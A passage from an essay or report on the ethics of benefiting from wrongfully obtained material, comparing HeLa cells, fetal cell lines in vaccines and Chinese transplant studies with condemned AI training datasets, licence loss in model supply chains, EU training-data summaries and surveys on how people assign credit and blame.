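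Three of the four companies have settled, all on confidential terms. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March, according to Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026). The estate's lawyers, in Seeger Weiss' *Henrietta Lacks*, list the Ultragenyx suit as still active, and in February the court set pretrial deadlines over the following year. Ultragenyx's report for the quarter to June does not list the suit among its material legal proceedings, which may mean only that the company doesn't expect it to cost much. The estate's lawyers have said they will probably sue more companies.

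The settlements do not establish that the companies believed they owed the family anything. Novartis never filed a response to the suit. It may have settled because it accepted the moral argument, because it wanted to avoid bad publicity, or because its lawyers noticed that it had lost its registration in Maryland in 2018.

### Cell lines from aborted fetuses

Several common vaccines depend on cells from two abortions in the 1960s. Manufacturers grow the viruses for rubella, chickenpox and hepatitis A vaccines in one of two cell lines, WI-38 or MRC-5. An American laboratory started WI-38 from the lungs of a fetus aborted in Sweden, and MRC-5 is a similar British line. The women had the abortions for their own reasons, and the cells have multiplied ever since, so making more vaccine doesn't require another abortion.

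The Catholic Church teaches that abortion is the killing of an innocent human being. Many people disagree, and may think there was no upstream wrong. But Meredith Wadman reports in *The Vaccine Race* (2017) that nobody asked the Swedish woman whether scientists could use the tissue, and people on both sides of the abortion debate could object to that.

To work out what vaccine makers and patients may do, the Vatican applies a doctrine of cooperation in evil that theologians developed over several centuries. It grades help with someone else's wrong by three distinctions:

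- *Formal or material*: formal cooperators share the wrongdoer's purpose, while material cooperators help without sharing it.
- *Immediate or mediate*: immediate cooperators take part in the wrongful act itself, while mediate cooperators do something else that makes it easier.
- *Proximate or remote*: mediate help can be close to the act or a long way from it.

In a bank robbery, a clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint gives immediate material cooperation. A man who rents the robbers a van, suspecting what it is for, gives mediate and proximate help, and the garage that sold them petrol gives remote help. If the man with the van hopes for a share of the money, his cooperation is formal, however little he does.

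The doctrine forbids formal cooperation altogether and nearly always forbids immediate cooperation. It allows mediate material cooperation for a good enough reason, and the reason must be stronger when the wrong is more serious or the help is closer to it. The doctrine has much in common with Lepora and Goodin's formula, but it is meant for deciding beforehand what one may do rather than for measuring blame.

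### How the Vatican graded makers and patients

In 2005 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican on bioethics, held that making vaccines with these lines and selling them was wrong in principle because it could encourage more abortions. It judged that health authorities that accepted the vaccines cooperated more closely than parents and doctors, whose link with the original abortion was material, mediate and very remote. It said parents could use the vaccines if there was no alternative, but should press for one. The Academy did not want the protest to endanger children and pregnant women, since rubella can badly damage a fetus.

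*Dignitas Personae*, which the Vatican's doctrinal office issued in 2008, is stricter with researchers. It says they should refuse to use cells derived from an abortion, even if they have no connection with whoever performed it, because using them may suggest that they accept it. Parents may still use a vaccine developed with such cells if their child's health is in danger, as long as they make their disagreement known. Within a company, people who decide to use the cells bear more responsibility than people who have no say in the decision.

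The same office considered Covid vaccines in December 2020. It allowed Catholics to take them if no ethically irreproachable vaccine was available, because the link to abortion was remote and the danger of the disease was grave. It also asked companies and governments to provide vaccines that raised no such problem. The American bishops preferred the vaccines of Pfizer and Moderna, which had used a fetal cell line only in tests, to that of AstraZeneca, which used one to produce its vaccine. An AI developer might similarly train a model on licensed text and use pirated books only to test it.

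The grading is sensible, but it is hard to see how a mother in 2005 could have cooperated, even very remotely, in an abortion from the 1960s, since nothing she did could have helped it happen. In 2020 the Vatican called her cooperation passive, which usually means failing to oppose a wrong, but she could not have opposed this one either. The Pontifical Academy for Life itself had already said in 2017 that using these vaccines no longer amounted to cooperation with abortion.

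The theologian Cathleen Kaveny offers a better description in "Appropriation of Evil" (2000). A cooperator contributes to what someone else will do, whereas an *appropriator* uses, for her own ends, the results of what someone else has already done. Appropriation mainly endangers the appropriator's own character, since she may get used to the wrong or start to feel grateful for it. This description fits the mother and the nurse, neither of whom helped anyone do wrong.

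The doctrine is more at home with future wrongs. Suppose again that the builder adds recent books to his dataset, and the lab downloads them for its next model. The grades for the lab's new copying would be roughly these:

| Party | Grade | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Formal if he wants labs to train on books without paying; otherwise material, mediate and proximate | He should stop |
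| Lab | Principal | It should stop |
| Firm | Material, mediate and fairly proximate | It needs a serious reason to keep paying, and should object |
| Hospital | Material, mediate and remote | It needs a modest reason, and should ask for a better model |
| Nurse | Material at most, and very remote | She may use the model, and could object if she finds out |

The firm pays in order to earn 2 million dollars, which is a weak reason if another supplier would do nearly as well. The hospital has a better reason if the model gives nurses more time with patients. The distinction in *Dignitas Personae* between people who decide and people who have no say also fits the hospital manager and the nurse.

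The rule for researchers would be much stricter for the firm, which would have to refuse the lab's model even if its payments had no effect on future copying. This seems right for a model trained on images of child abuse, but too strict for one trained on scraped web pages.

### Transplant studies from China

The HeLa and fetal cells were taken long before most people used the cell lines. That may not be true of research on organ transplants in China. *The Use of Organs from Executed Prisoners in China* (Romano and Piazza, 2012) reported that 65% of transplants there came from dead donors and over 90% of those donors were executed prisoners. Together these figures imply that executed prisoners supplied organs for nearly three in five transplants. International standards reject such organs because a person awaiting execution cannot freely agree to give them.

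The Australian bioethicist Wendy Rogers and six colleagues examined how medical journals had handled transplant research from mainland China in a 2019 review in BMJ Open. They searched three databases for English-language papers published between January 2000 and April 2017 about people who had received hearts, livers or lungs there, and found 445 studies covering 85,477 transplants. They then checked the papers against three professional standards. Under these standards, which The Medical Republic's *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?* sets out, journals should not publish research that uses material from executed prisoners, lacks ethics committee approval or lacks the donors' consent.

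Of the 445 papers, 412 did not say whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 did not say whether the donors had consented. Yet 73% reported approval from an ethics committee, according to ScienceAlert. Presumably many of the committees considered the patients who received the organs but not the people the organs came from. Nineteen of the papers that said no organs came from prisoners included transplants done before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

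The review measured what the papers reported, so it could not show that any particular organ came from a prisoner. But a living person can't donate a heart, so a reader who knew that over 90% of dead donors were prisoners had good reason to suspect that almost any paper about heart transplants involved prisoners' organs. The hospital has much weaker grounds for suspicion about its chatbot.

### What the journals did

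Rogers and her colleagues called for journals to retract all papers based on organs from executed prisoners, and for an international summit on how to handle Chinese transplant research. A later post on the BMJ's website also called for an immediate moratorium on new papers, because nobody could verify that the organs came only from volunteers. ETAC, a group that campaigns against transplant abuse in China, reports in *Fifteen science papers retracted over suspicion authors used organs harvested from prisoners* that the first fifteen retractions came from PLOS ONE and Transplantation.

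According to one *Retraction* (2019) in PLOS ONE, the authors told the journal that most of the organs at their centre between 2004 and 2008 had come from executed prisoners. Another paper said that every donor or family had consented, but its *Retraction* (2019), also in PLOS ONE, states that the authors produced no documents to support this.

A third team's first author said that they had taken no part in the donations or the surgery and had studied only the patients who received the organs. PLOS ONE still withdrew the paper, and its *Retraction* (2019) adds that the ethics approval was dated after the study had begun to recruit patients. The firm could likewise say that it had nothing to do with the books and trained only on nursing manuals. Both defences are true, and they are good answers to a charge of having committed the original wrong, but they don't answer the complaint that the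 work depends on that wrong and may help to reward it.

By October 2025, journals had retracted only 44 of the 445 papers, or about 10%, and at least 17 others still carried warnings from 2019 and 2020, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). Rogers and her colleagues had not written to the journals after publishing their review. Rogers thinks a recent rise in retractions may be due to Simone Francis, a volunteer who emailed every journal in late 2024 and 2025, but the publisher Elsevier attributes its eight latest retractions to a 2023 complaint.

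More retractions followed in 2026. According to ETAC's *In the news*, the publisher Wolters Kluwer retracted nine papers, and both it and Elsevier tightened the rules for authors at some of their transplant journals. In July, Transplant International withdrew a study of emergency liver transplants because, according to its *Retraction* (2026), the authors and their institution had not answered repeated requests to say where the organs came from. Molecular Oncology withdrew another paper in August for similar reasons, but its *RETRACTION* (2026) also cites duplicated graphs, so the journal might have withdrawn that paper anyway.

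These journals retracted papers whose authors could not show that the organs came from volunteers, so the journals did not have to prove that any came from prisoners. Caplan, Rockman and Turka had already announced such a rule for new papers at an American medical journal. When the hospital renews its contract, it could likewise refuse any model whose supplier can't document where the training data came from. This would spare the hospital a long search of its own.

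### If the wrong is still going on

China announced in December 2014 that from the start of 2015 it would use only organs that citizens had donated voluntarily. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* (Allison, Caplan and colleagues, 2015) notes that many doctors around the world believed China had then stopped using organs from death-row prisoners. Others doubt it. *Why journals should stop publishing transplantation research from China* (Sharif, 2021) describes as credible the allegations that surgeons take organs on a large scale from prisoners of conscience, people jailed for their beliefs. The Chinese government denies the allegations.

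In *Against the use and publication of contemporary unethical research*, Higgins and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for using unethical research, but argue that these reasons fail while the unethical practice is ongoing. They argue that using the research then weakens efforts to stop the practice and makes users complicit in continuing harm. They want journals to stop publishing such studies and retract those already published, and they want readers not to use any that remain in print.

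The case for refusing new papers is strong. A publication in a respected journal helps a surgeon's career, so a ban takes away one reward for work that depends on these organs. The effect may be small, since hospitals also earn money from transplants, but a journal gives up very little by asking for proof of consent. Retracting a study of operations from 2004 can do much less to protect anyone now. Surgeons might still learn from it that a paper they publish today could be withdrawn later, and readers learn that the journal no longer stands behind the work.

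Telling doctors not to use the papers at all is harder to defend. If a paper contained the only good evidence on how to treat a dying patient, a doctor who ignored it would let the patient die for the sake of a tiny effect on surgeons in China. But surgeons in many countries publish on heart, liver and lung transplants from consenting donors, so such cases must be rare. A doctor who relied on such a paper could say openly where the results came from, as careful users of the Pernkopf atlas do.

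### Which account fits which case

The cases differ in several ways that matter to complicity:

| | HeLa cells | Fetal cell lines | Transplant studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the wrong | Companies use descendants of the cells themselves | Makers use descendants of the cells; patients receive a vaccine | Researchers study people who received the organs; readers use the results |
| Does the wrong continue? | The taking ended in 1951, but the DNA still affects the family's privacy | The abortions are over, though scientists occasionally start new lines | Disputed |
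| Substitutes | Other cell lines exist, but a great deal of research relies on HeLa | Often none for patients; makers could develop some | Studies from countries with volunteer donors |
| Who paid | At least three companies settled with the estate, on secret terms | Nobody paid the women; some objectors went without vaccines | Some authors lost papers; the journals paid the donors' families nothing |

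The idea that beneficiaries owe something to victims best predicts how the Lacks family pursued its claims. The estate sued companies that it says made money from the cells, and nobody has asked patients to compensate the family for the polio vaccines they received. A causal account would predict no claim, since none of the companies could have influenced what happened in 1951. But Butt thinks that wrongdoers should pay before beneficiaries do, so the beneficiary account wrongly predicts that the estate would pursue Johns Hopkins before the drug companies.

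Lepora and Goodin's account best explains the Vatican's position on the fetal cell lines. The Vatican was strictest with vaccine makers, who could encourage further abortions, and most lenient with parents, who had little influence and did not share the purpose of whoever performed the abortion. But the account does not explain why parents who may use a vaccine must also say that they object. Donohue's account does, because parents who stay silent may seem to approve.

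Causal contribution also explains why campaigners want journals to refuse new transplant papers. It explains the retractions less well, since most of the operations took place long ago. Donohue's account fits the retractions better, because a journal that leaves a paper in print continues to present it as acceptable research. Kutz's account helps least in all three cases, because hardly any of the users shared a plan with the people who took the tissue.

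None of these theories predicts how slowly the journals acted. If they had responded mainly to the seriousness of the wrong, they would have done much more in 2019, when the review named the papers. Many seem to have waited until someone wrote to them directly, and some even then did not reply.

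## Studies of what happens to datasets after they are condemned

The creators of a condemned dataset can take down their own copy, but they can't reach the copies on other people's computers or the *derivatives*, which are the datasets and models that others have made from it. Several studies have traced where datasets went after they were condemned. These studies bear on the most common excuse of people who fine-tune or deploy models, which is that they did not know the data was wrongfully obtained.

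### Three datasets of faces and people

The fullest of these studies, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), examined three datasets used to teach computers to recognise people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, was still in circulation. MS-Celeb-1M was a large collection of face photographs from Microsoft. DukeMTMC was video of people on the campus of Duke University, and its makers had departed from research ethics guidelines by filming outdoors and releasing the footage without protections. The latter two disappeared from their official websites in April 2019, after critics publicised how their creators had collected the data and how others were using it.

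The team listed 41 derivatives of the three datasets and gathered the papers that cited the originals or the derivatives. Peng then read a sample of 946 papers to see which had used the data. For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample covered about a fifth of the papers. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the other four-fifths were similar, the totals for 2020 would be roughly 275 and 370. These figures are probably too low, because the team kept finding derivatives that were not on its list.

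Papers take months to appear, so some of these researchers may have finished their experiments before April 2019. But that can hardly be true of everyone who published up to the end of 2020.

Most of the later use was of derived datasets. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal, at least 116 of which used a derived dataset. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images of individual people cropped from the video, which researchers used to test whether a program could recognise the same person again. Making it seems to have required no new filming or manual work, and it stayed free to download after the original was removed. MS-Celeb-1M itself was still available on two file-sharing sites, and 20 repositories of models trained on it were still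 online.

These figures count each use of the data the same way, regardless of why the researcher used it or whether they were to blame. One researcher may never have heard of the withdrawal. Another may have known and used DukeMTMC anyway, because reviewers wanted a comparison with earlier results on the same images. A third may have been studying what was wrong with the dataset, which is a good reason to keep some access to it.

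Peng and colleagues separate blame from responsibility, and argue that someone who is not to blame for a harm may still be well placed to prevent it. They would give some of this responsibility to the committees that choose papers for conferences, which could require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and check whether the datasets have been withdrawn. This is close to Young's view that people should act where they have power, and these committees have a good deal of power because researchers need to publish.

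### Withdrawals without reasons

Researchers who kept using the datasets had poor information about the withdrawals. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised and admitted to breaking the guidelines, but not on any official page. The licences disappeared with the websites. The MS-Celeb-1M licence had forbidden people to share the dataset or anything made from it, so when Microsoft took down the website, it also removed the clearest statement that nobody else should share the data.

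| Dataset | Why it came down | What a later visitor would find |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Criticism over privacy, though Microsoft gave another reason | A page of filler text |
| DukeMTMC | Breach of ethics guidelines | An error message |
| Tiny Images | Offensive labels and lack of consent | On one widely used index, a warning not to use it |
| LAION-5B | Images of child sexual abuse | A cleaned replacement |

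Only the warning on Tiny Images, a set of small pictures for training image recognition, gives visitors clear instructions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) prints it as an example and notes that there is still no standard way to withdraw a dataset. Creators often give no reason for a withdrawal and don't say whether people who already have the data should stop using it. The University of Vienna handled this better in 1997, when it sent a letter to libraries.

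Later work suggests that the face datasets were not unusual. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes research on six popular datasets that were withdrawn for reasons including privacy violations, lack of consent and breaches of ethics rules. The researchers found all six still in use afterwards. The guide calls these "zombie datasets". They can also remain inside larger datasets, where a user would not recognise them by name.

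Condemned datasets stay in use more easily in a field whose habits are already permissive. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) contrast machine learning with disciplines that collect data more carefully, and quote a data scientist who said, "if it is available to us, we ingest it". Someone with that attitude takes being able to download a dataset as permission to use it.

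### LAION-5B and the models already trained on it

The withdrawal of LAION-5B was much clearer, and nobody disputed the reason. The dataset was a list of web addresses and captions for about 5 billion images, extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, explain how this kind of list is made. A program collects images and their captions, about 50 billion pairs in this case. An AI model then scores how well each caption matches its image, and the program discards the pairs with low scores. Nobody looks at the images one by one, because there are far too many.

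The images of child sexual abuse came to light in a December 2023 report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Wang and colleagues write of hundreds of known images and Hong and colleagues of thousands. The difference may depend on whether one counts confirmed or suspected images. The builders withdrew the dataset that month. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that they released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, without the links to the images Thiel had detected.

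The new version helps people who train models from now on. But taking down a list of links does not delete the pictures that others have already downloaded, and it does not change existing models. Developers had used datasets of this kind to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, each of which has tens of millions of users, even though LAION had said the data were not ready for commercial use. CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion pairs, draws on the same archive, and its builders say that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. A trainer who avoids LAION-5B may therefore get much of the same material from CommonPool.

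The best-documented case further down the chain is PLIP, the pathology model whose makers used 32,000 of the LAION-5B images. Wang and colleagues criticise them for not filtering these rigorously for illegal material, but the chance that any of it got in seems small. Suppose LAION-5B contained 3,000 illegal images, spread evenly among its 5 billion links. A random selection of 32,000 would contain

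32,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 × 3,000 ≈ 0.02

of them on average, or about one chance in fifty of containing any. PLIP's makers wanted pictures of diseased tissue, so the real chance is probably lower. The four medical models built on PLIP depended on a dataset with a terrible flaw, but the flaw itself probably never reached them.

Wang and colleagues focus more on timing. Researchers can publish in good faith and learn months or years later that something they relied on was unacceptable. PLIP's makers published in 2023, before Thiel's report, and had no reason to expect it. At least one of the four later models, which predicts features of breast tumours, came out in 2024, after the news was public. Its developers would have had to connect a story about image generators with a component of their own program themselves, because the usual records would not have shown the connection.

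As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a public, machine-readable register that links each model to the models and datasets it was built from. If somebody condemned a dataset, the register could alert everyone whose work descended from it. By 2024, they had made records for just over 50 models. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets and models, had begun to show which models derive from which, but only to a limited extent.

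### Licences that disappear along the way

A licence could warn later users of a dataset without any register, but people who pass on the data often fail to pass on the terms, as they are supposed to. Microsoft had released MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories offering models trained on it. Only 3 kept that restriction, and the other 18 used licences that allowed commercial use.

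The team also read 14 online discussions in which people asked whether they could sell products based on models trained on non-commercial data. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not apply to the models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A company that trained a model for sale on such data would fairly clearly break the licence. Downloading a model someone else had trained on the same data has much the same effect and appears to be common. This evidence is anecdotal, as the team says, but none of these studies comes closer to recording a motive.

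Two larger audits have since measured how often licence restrictions are lost. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected the licences of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, and followed popular models into software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 20.7% of the models trained on datasets that forbade commercial use kept the same kind of licence. In 35.5% of the links from model to software, restrictive terms were replaced with a permissive licence, which lets anyone use the material for almost any purpose.

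The following year, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence, which by default means that nobody has given permission. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence that imposed real obligations survived less than 7% of the time.

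In the audit, 1,656 applications used the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has a permissive licence label. Its page lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no licence, and three require anyone who adapts them to share the result on the same terms. The pirated book collection Books3 also circulated with a permissive licence label, although whoever attached it had no right to license the books.

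Both audits compare labels rather than legal texts, so the percentages overstate how many people broke a licence. For example, a programmer can put her own code under a permissive licence while the model it calls keeps its original terms. A missing licence also does not prove that anyone took the data wrongfully, since the creator may have left the field blank. The audits do show that a buyer can learn very little from a model's label about the data behind it. Even permissive labels are hard to check. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models with such labels included both the full licence and a notice naming the rights holder.

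The most-used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model was given a definite licence although its data had none. Correcting the records of a few famous datasets would therefore improve many chains. But these findings cover only models whose makers disclose their training data, which on Hugging Face is 7.1% of models.

### What developers now have to publish

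The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained them on. The requirement already applies to models released since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help rights holders judge how far a developer respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

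Small developers were the first to comply with the requirement to publish summaries of their training content. By January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss open model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, though its document may not have been meant as an official summary. The document's answer to a question about public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

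In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the same researchers argue that if small teams can publish a good summary, rich companies can too. This rebuts the excuse that it is too much work, but the companies don't necessarily face the same choice as small teams, because a lab with copyright suits against it has more to lose from being precise.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, and more summaries appeared. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most earned about a C for transparency and a lower grade for usefulness. The form has a field for the websites a developer has crawled, but no developer had named any. Most mentioned Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could work out which pages they had used. Few explained what they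 do when a public dataset they have relied on is taken down, as LAION-5B was.

The researchers' running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and another 46 appear to be missing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. Two models from Pleias, a much smaller developer, have the best grades, with an A+ on both measures.

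OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names just one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest in general terms such as reference materials and source code. The corresponding entry in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is the same apart from the name of the model.

A summary could follow the form exactly and still leave out a pirate library. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type they used. Suppose the 100,000 books in the invented chain average 100,000 words each, for a total of 10 billion words, and the lab also trained on 5 trillion words from Common Crawl. The books would then make up about 0.2% of the public text. The lab could include them under "other publicly available datasets", and the firm could read the whole summary without learning that the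 lab had used them.

California has had a similar law since January 2026, with similarly vague results. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, thinks that more detail would not be enough, because a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer chose them or how anyone could object. This is right if the aim is to judge the lab, since whether it used the pirate library to save money or because an engineer never thought about it affects how much it is to blame. But a hospital deciding whether to sign a contract can manage without the reasons, and would be much better off just knowing that the training data included the pirated books.

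### Whether a careful buyer can find out

How much a buyer can learn about a model's training data now depends on the model. For Apertus or the Pleias models, she could answer most of her questions by spending an afternoon with the published summary. If an open model's page lists its datasets, she can look each one up, though this is slow when she has to trace them through research papers. Peng and colleagues checked 60 papers and found that only 6 gave the location of the data they had used. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, she can learn little more from the public documents than that much of the data came from the web.

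This does not make ignorance a complete excuse for users of the big commercial models. Lepora and Goodin's measure of responsibility includes what a person could and should have found out. The hospital could not have discovered the books by reading, but it knows that it lacks information about the training data, and it knows who has that information. Similarly, a customer who buys from a bicycle shop that refuses to say where it gets its stock is taking a risk that Anna, who bought from a respectable shop, was not.

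Jewitt and colleagues advise developers to treat missing information about training data as a warning in itself. How strong a warning it is depends on how many honest developers also keep quiet. Suppose 30% of models contain wrongfully obtained data. Suppose too that 10% of the clean models disclose their data and 1% of the others do, which comes close to the rate of disclosure on Hugging Face. The chance that an undisclosed model is tainted is then

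(0.30 × 0.99) ÷ (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 32%,

which is barely more than the 30% we started with. When almost nobody discloses anything, silence means very little.

If a law persuaded 90% of the clean developers to disclose properly, and only 10% of the others, the same calculation shows that (0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10), or about 79%, of the developers who disclosed properly would be clean. A hospital that bought an undocumented model in that world couldn't reasonably say that it suspected nothing. The European rules could therefore weaken the excuse of ignorance even for people who never read a summary, provided that good summaries become normal. They aren't normal yet, since most of the large developers have a C or a D.

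### When ignorance is reasonable and when it is chosen

Researchers can reasonably be unaware of a dataset's problems for only a limited time after its creators post a withdrawal notice. A researcher who downloaded DukeMTMC in 2018 could assume that a well-known university had followed its own rules. By 2020 she had less excuse. But the official page showed only an error message, which might have meant that the server had moved, and if she used DukeMTMC-ReID, she may never have visited that page. The dataset's creators are therefore partly responsible for her ignorance. Someone who reads the warning on Tiny Images and then downloads it elsewhere cannot claim ignorance.

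It is sensible to check for withdrawal notices when first downloading the data, when publishing work that relies on them, and when a contract comes up for renewal, since nobody can check every day. Conference committees and hospital purchasing departments could make the check routine, and it would then take a few minutes. A hospital can also shift most of the work to its supplier by requiring the supplier to report any withdrawal.

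News of a problem in a dataset creates duties but does not make earlier conduct blameworthy. Developers who built on PLIP before December 2023 did nothing wrong by trusting it. After that, they had a reason to ask its makers about the 32,000 images. Thiel had found illegal images partly by matching their digital fingerprints to those of known abuse images, and someone with proper authority could check the 32,000 the same way fairly quickly. A developer who heard the news and did not ask would be to blame, even if every image turned out to be harmless.

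Chosen ignorance is harder to recognise from outside and cannot be detected by counting papers or licences. One sign is how carefully a buyer checked other things. A firm that spent three weeks on a model's speed, security and price, and had its lawyers read the terms twice, had time to ask about the training data. Another sign is a convenient belief, such as that data licences never apply to models. The belief might be legally correct, but someone who holds it because the alternative would be inconvenient has not looked into the matter.

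The firm in the invented chain has had a reason to ask since it read the press reports, while the nurse still has none. The hospital should ask the firm in writing before renewing, though it may well get no answer. If it renews anyway, it can't claim that nothing had made it wonder about the books, even though it can still say it didn't know about them.

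## Surveys and experiments on how people judge users and beneficiaries

Philosophers who write about complicity and benefit often appeal to what most people would say about an imaginary case. Knight, for instance, expected his readers to agree that a beneficiary should give a victim of injustice no more help than they give someone equally poor through bad luck. Philosophers tend to check such claims only against their own reactions, but they can also ask other people.

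### Whether a beneficiary owes the victim in particular

Lindauer and Barry tested Knight's case in "Moral Judgment and the Duties of Innocent Beneficiaries of Injustice" (2017). They ran four experiments with Americans on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 42 to 48 people in each. In the first, Walter has received $10,000 because of an injustice he had nothing to do with, and nobody can find the people responsible. John, the victim, earns just enough to live on, and so does Hugh, who has had bad luck. Walter can manage without the money and thinks he should give some of it away. Participants divided the $10,000 among the three men.

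On average they gave John about twice as much as Hugh and let Walter keep roughly $3,000. Only three of the 47 gave John everything, as the rule Knight was attacking requires.

The other experiments changed who else needed money and whether someone had already helped:

| What changed | John's average share | Other average shares | Favoured John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original case) | $4,591 | Hugh $2,384 | 64% |
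| Hugh is the victim of a different injustice | $4,902 | Hugh $2,299 | 71% |
| Bill, who has had bad luck, joins them, and a stranger has fully compensated all three | $3,155 | Hugh $1,533, Bill $1,486 | 50% |
| As above, and the three no longer mind what happened | $3,038 | Hugh $1,643, Bill $1,174 | 32% |

The second result suggests that people think Walter owes something to John in particular, not just to victims of injustice in general. The last two results are more surprising, because Butt thinks a beneficiary owes nothing once someone else has paid the victim in full, yet John still received the largest average share. In the fourth experiment that average is misleading, because only about a third of participants favoured John and their large gifts pulled it up. Lindauer and Barry suggest that many of the others wanted something like *disgorgement*, in which Walter gives up the money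 because of how he got it, regardless of who receives it. On that view, a hospital would still have to give up its gain after the lab had paid the authors, but it could give the money to a children's library.

Lindauer and Barry conclude that philosophers who used such cases against the beneficiary principle can't now ignore how people respond to them. They accept that the experiments don't provide a principle that explains the responses. Some participants may have suspected that the $10,000 was really John's. Lindauer and Barry reply that these participants would have given him all of it. But someone who was unsure whose money it was might well have given him half.

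The experiments also don't show whether people think a beneficiary should pay more than Knight's bystander, who is equally rich but gained nothing from the injustice. This comparison matters most to the hospital, but the experiments show only whom people think the beneficiary should pay.

### What surgeons think about using the Pernkopf atlas

Researchers have also asked people about tainted material they might use themselves. *Nerve surgeons' assessment of the role of Eduard Pernkopf's atlas* (2019) reports a survey of 182 surgeons about the anatomy atlas, whose pictures probably show people the Nazis executed. Of the surgeons, 59% had heard of the atlas and 13% were using it. After reading its history, 69% said they were comfortable using it, 15% uncomfortable and 17% undecided.

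The researchers then proposed four conditions: a statement of the atlas's history, agreement among bioethicists, approval by a rabbinical court, and a memorial to the victims. About three quarters of those who had been undecided or uncomfortable now said they would use it. Only 6% of all respondents would not use it under any conditions, while 29% would have used it without conditions. The statement of its history was the most popular condition, which fits Polak's view that users must say what the pictures are.

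These figures probably overstate how comfortable nerve surgeons are. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and nearly two thirds of the respondents came through a teaching website co-founded by Susan Mackinnon, who co-wrote the survey and uses the atlas herself. Opinion was more divided among the 20 respondents of Jewish descent. Eight were comfortable after reading the history and nine were not, though 15 accepted the atlas under the four conditions. That group is too small to support firm conclusions, but a large majority can include very few of the people with most reason to object.

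In a parallel survey of 181 surgeons who operate on the mouth, jaw and face, *Oral and maxillofacial surgeons' assessment of the role of Pernkopf's atlas* found that only 42% were comfortable using the atlas, although the same conditions again persuaded three quarters of the rest. Nerve surgeons may have been more accepting because the atlas is more useful to them, and a patient's need is a respectable reason for using it. But people also find it easier to approve of things they want to use. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and a survey of hospital managers about AI models that save them money would raise the same doubt.

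### Credit and blame for what a model writes

The largest of the AI experiments measured how people judge the user. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ran the same experiment in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, with 1,802 participants in total. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin had written the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post then did a lot of good or a lot of harm, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

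When the post did good, participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand, by 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the handwritten version in Singapore. The personalised model restored most of the credit everywhere except in China, where it made no clear difference. When the post did harm, the type of model hardly affected blame, though British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for using none.

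The experiment varied what the model produced and whether it was personalised, but not how the training data was obtained, so it can't show whether people would think less of Robin for using a model trained on pirated books. Some participants cared whose work the model drew on. One woman in Singapore gave Robin credit because the personalised output came from Robin's own work and was "not statistically derived from the masses". But she may have been thinking about Robin's effort rather than what Robin owed to other writers.

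The results suggest that people assign credit and blame differently. People gave Robin less credit when a standard model did most of the work, but no less blame. A nurse who says that software wrote her handover notes may therefore get less credit for good notes but still be blamed for dangerous ones.

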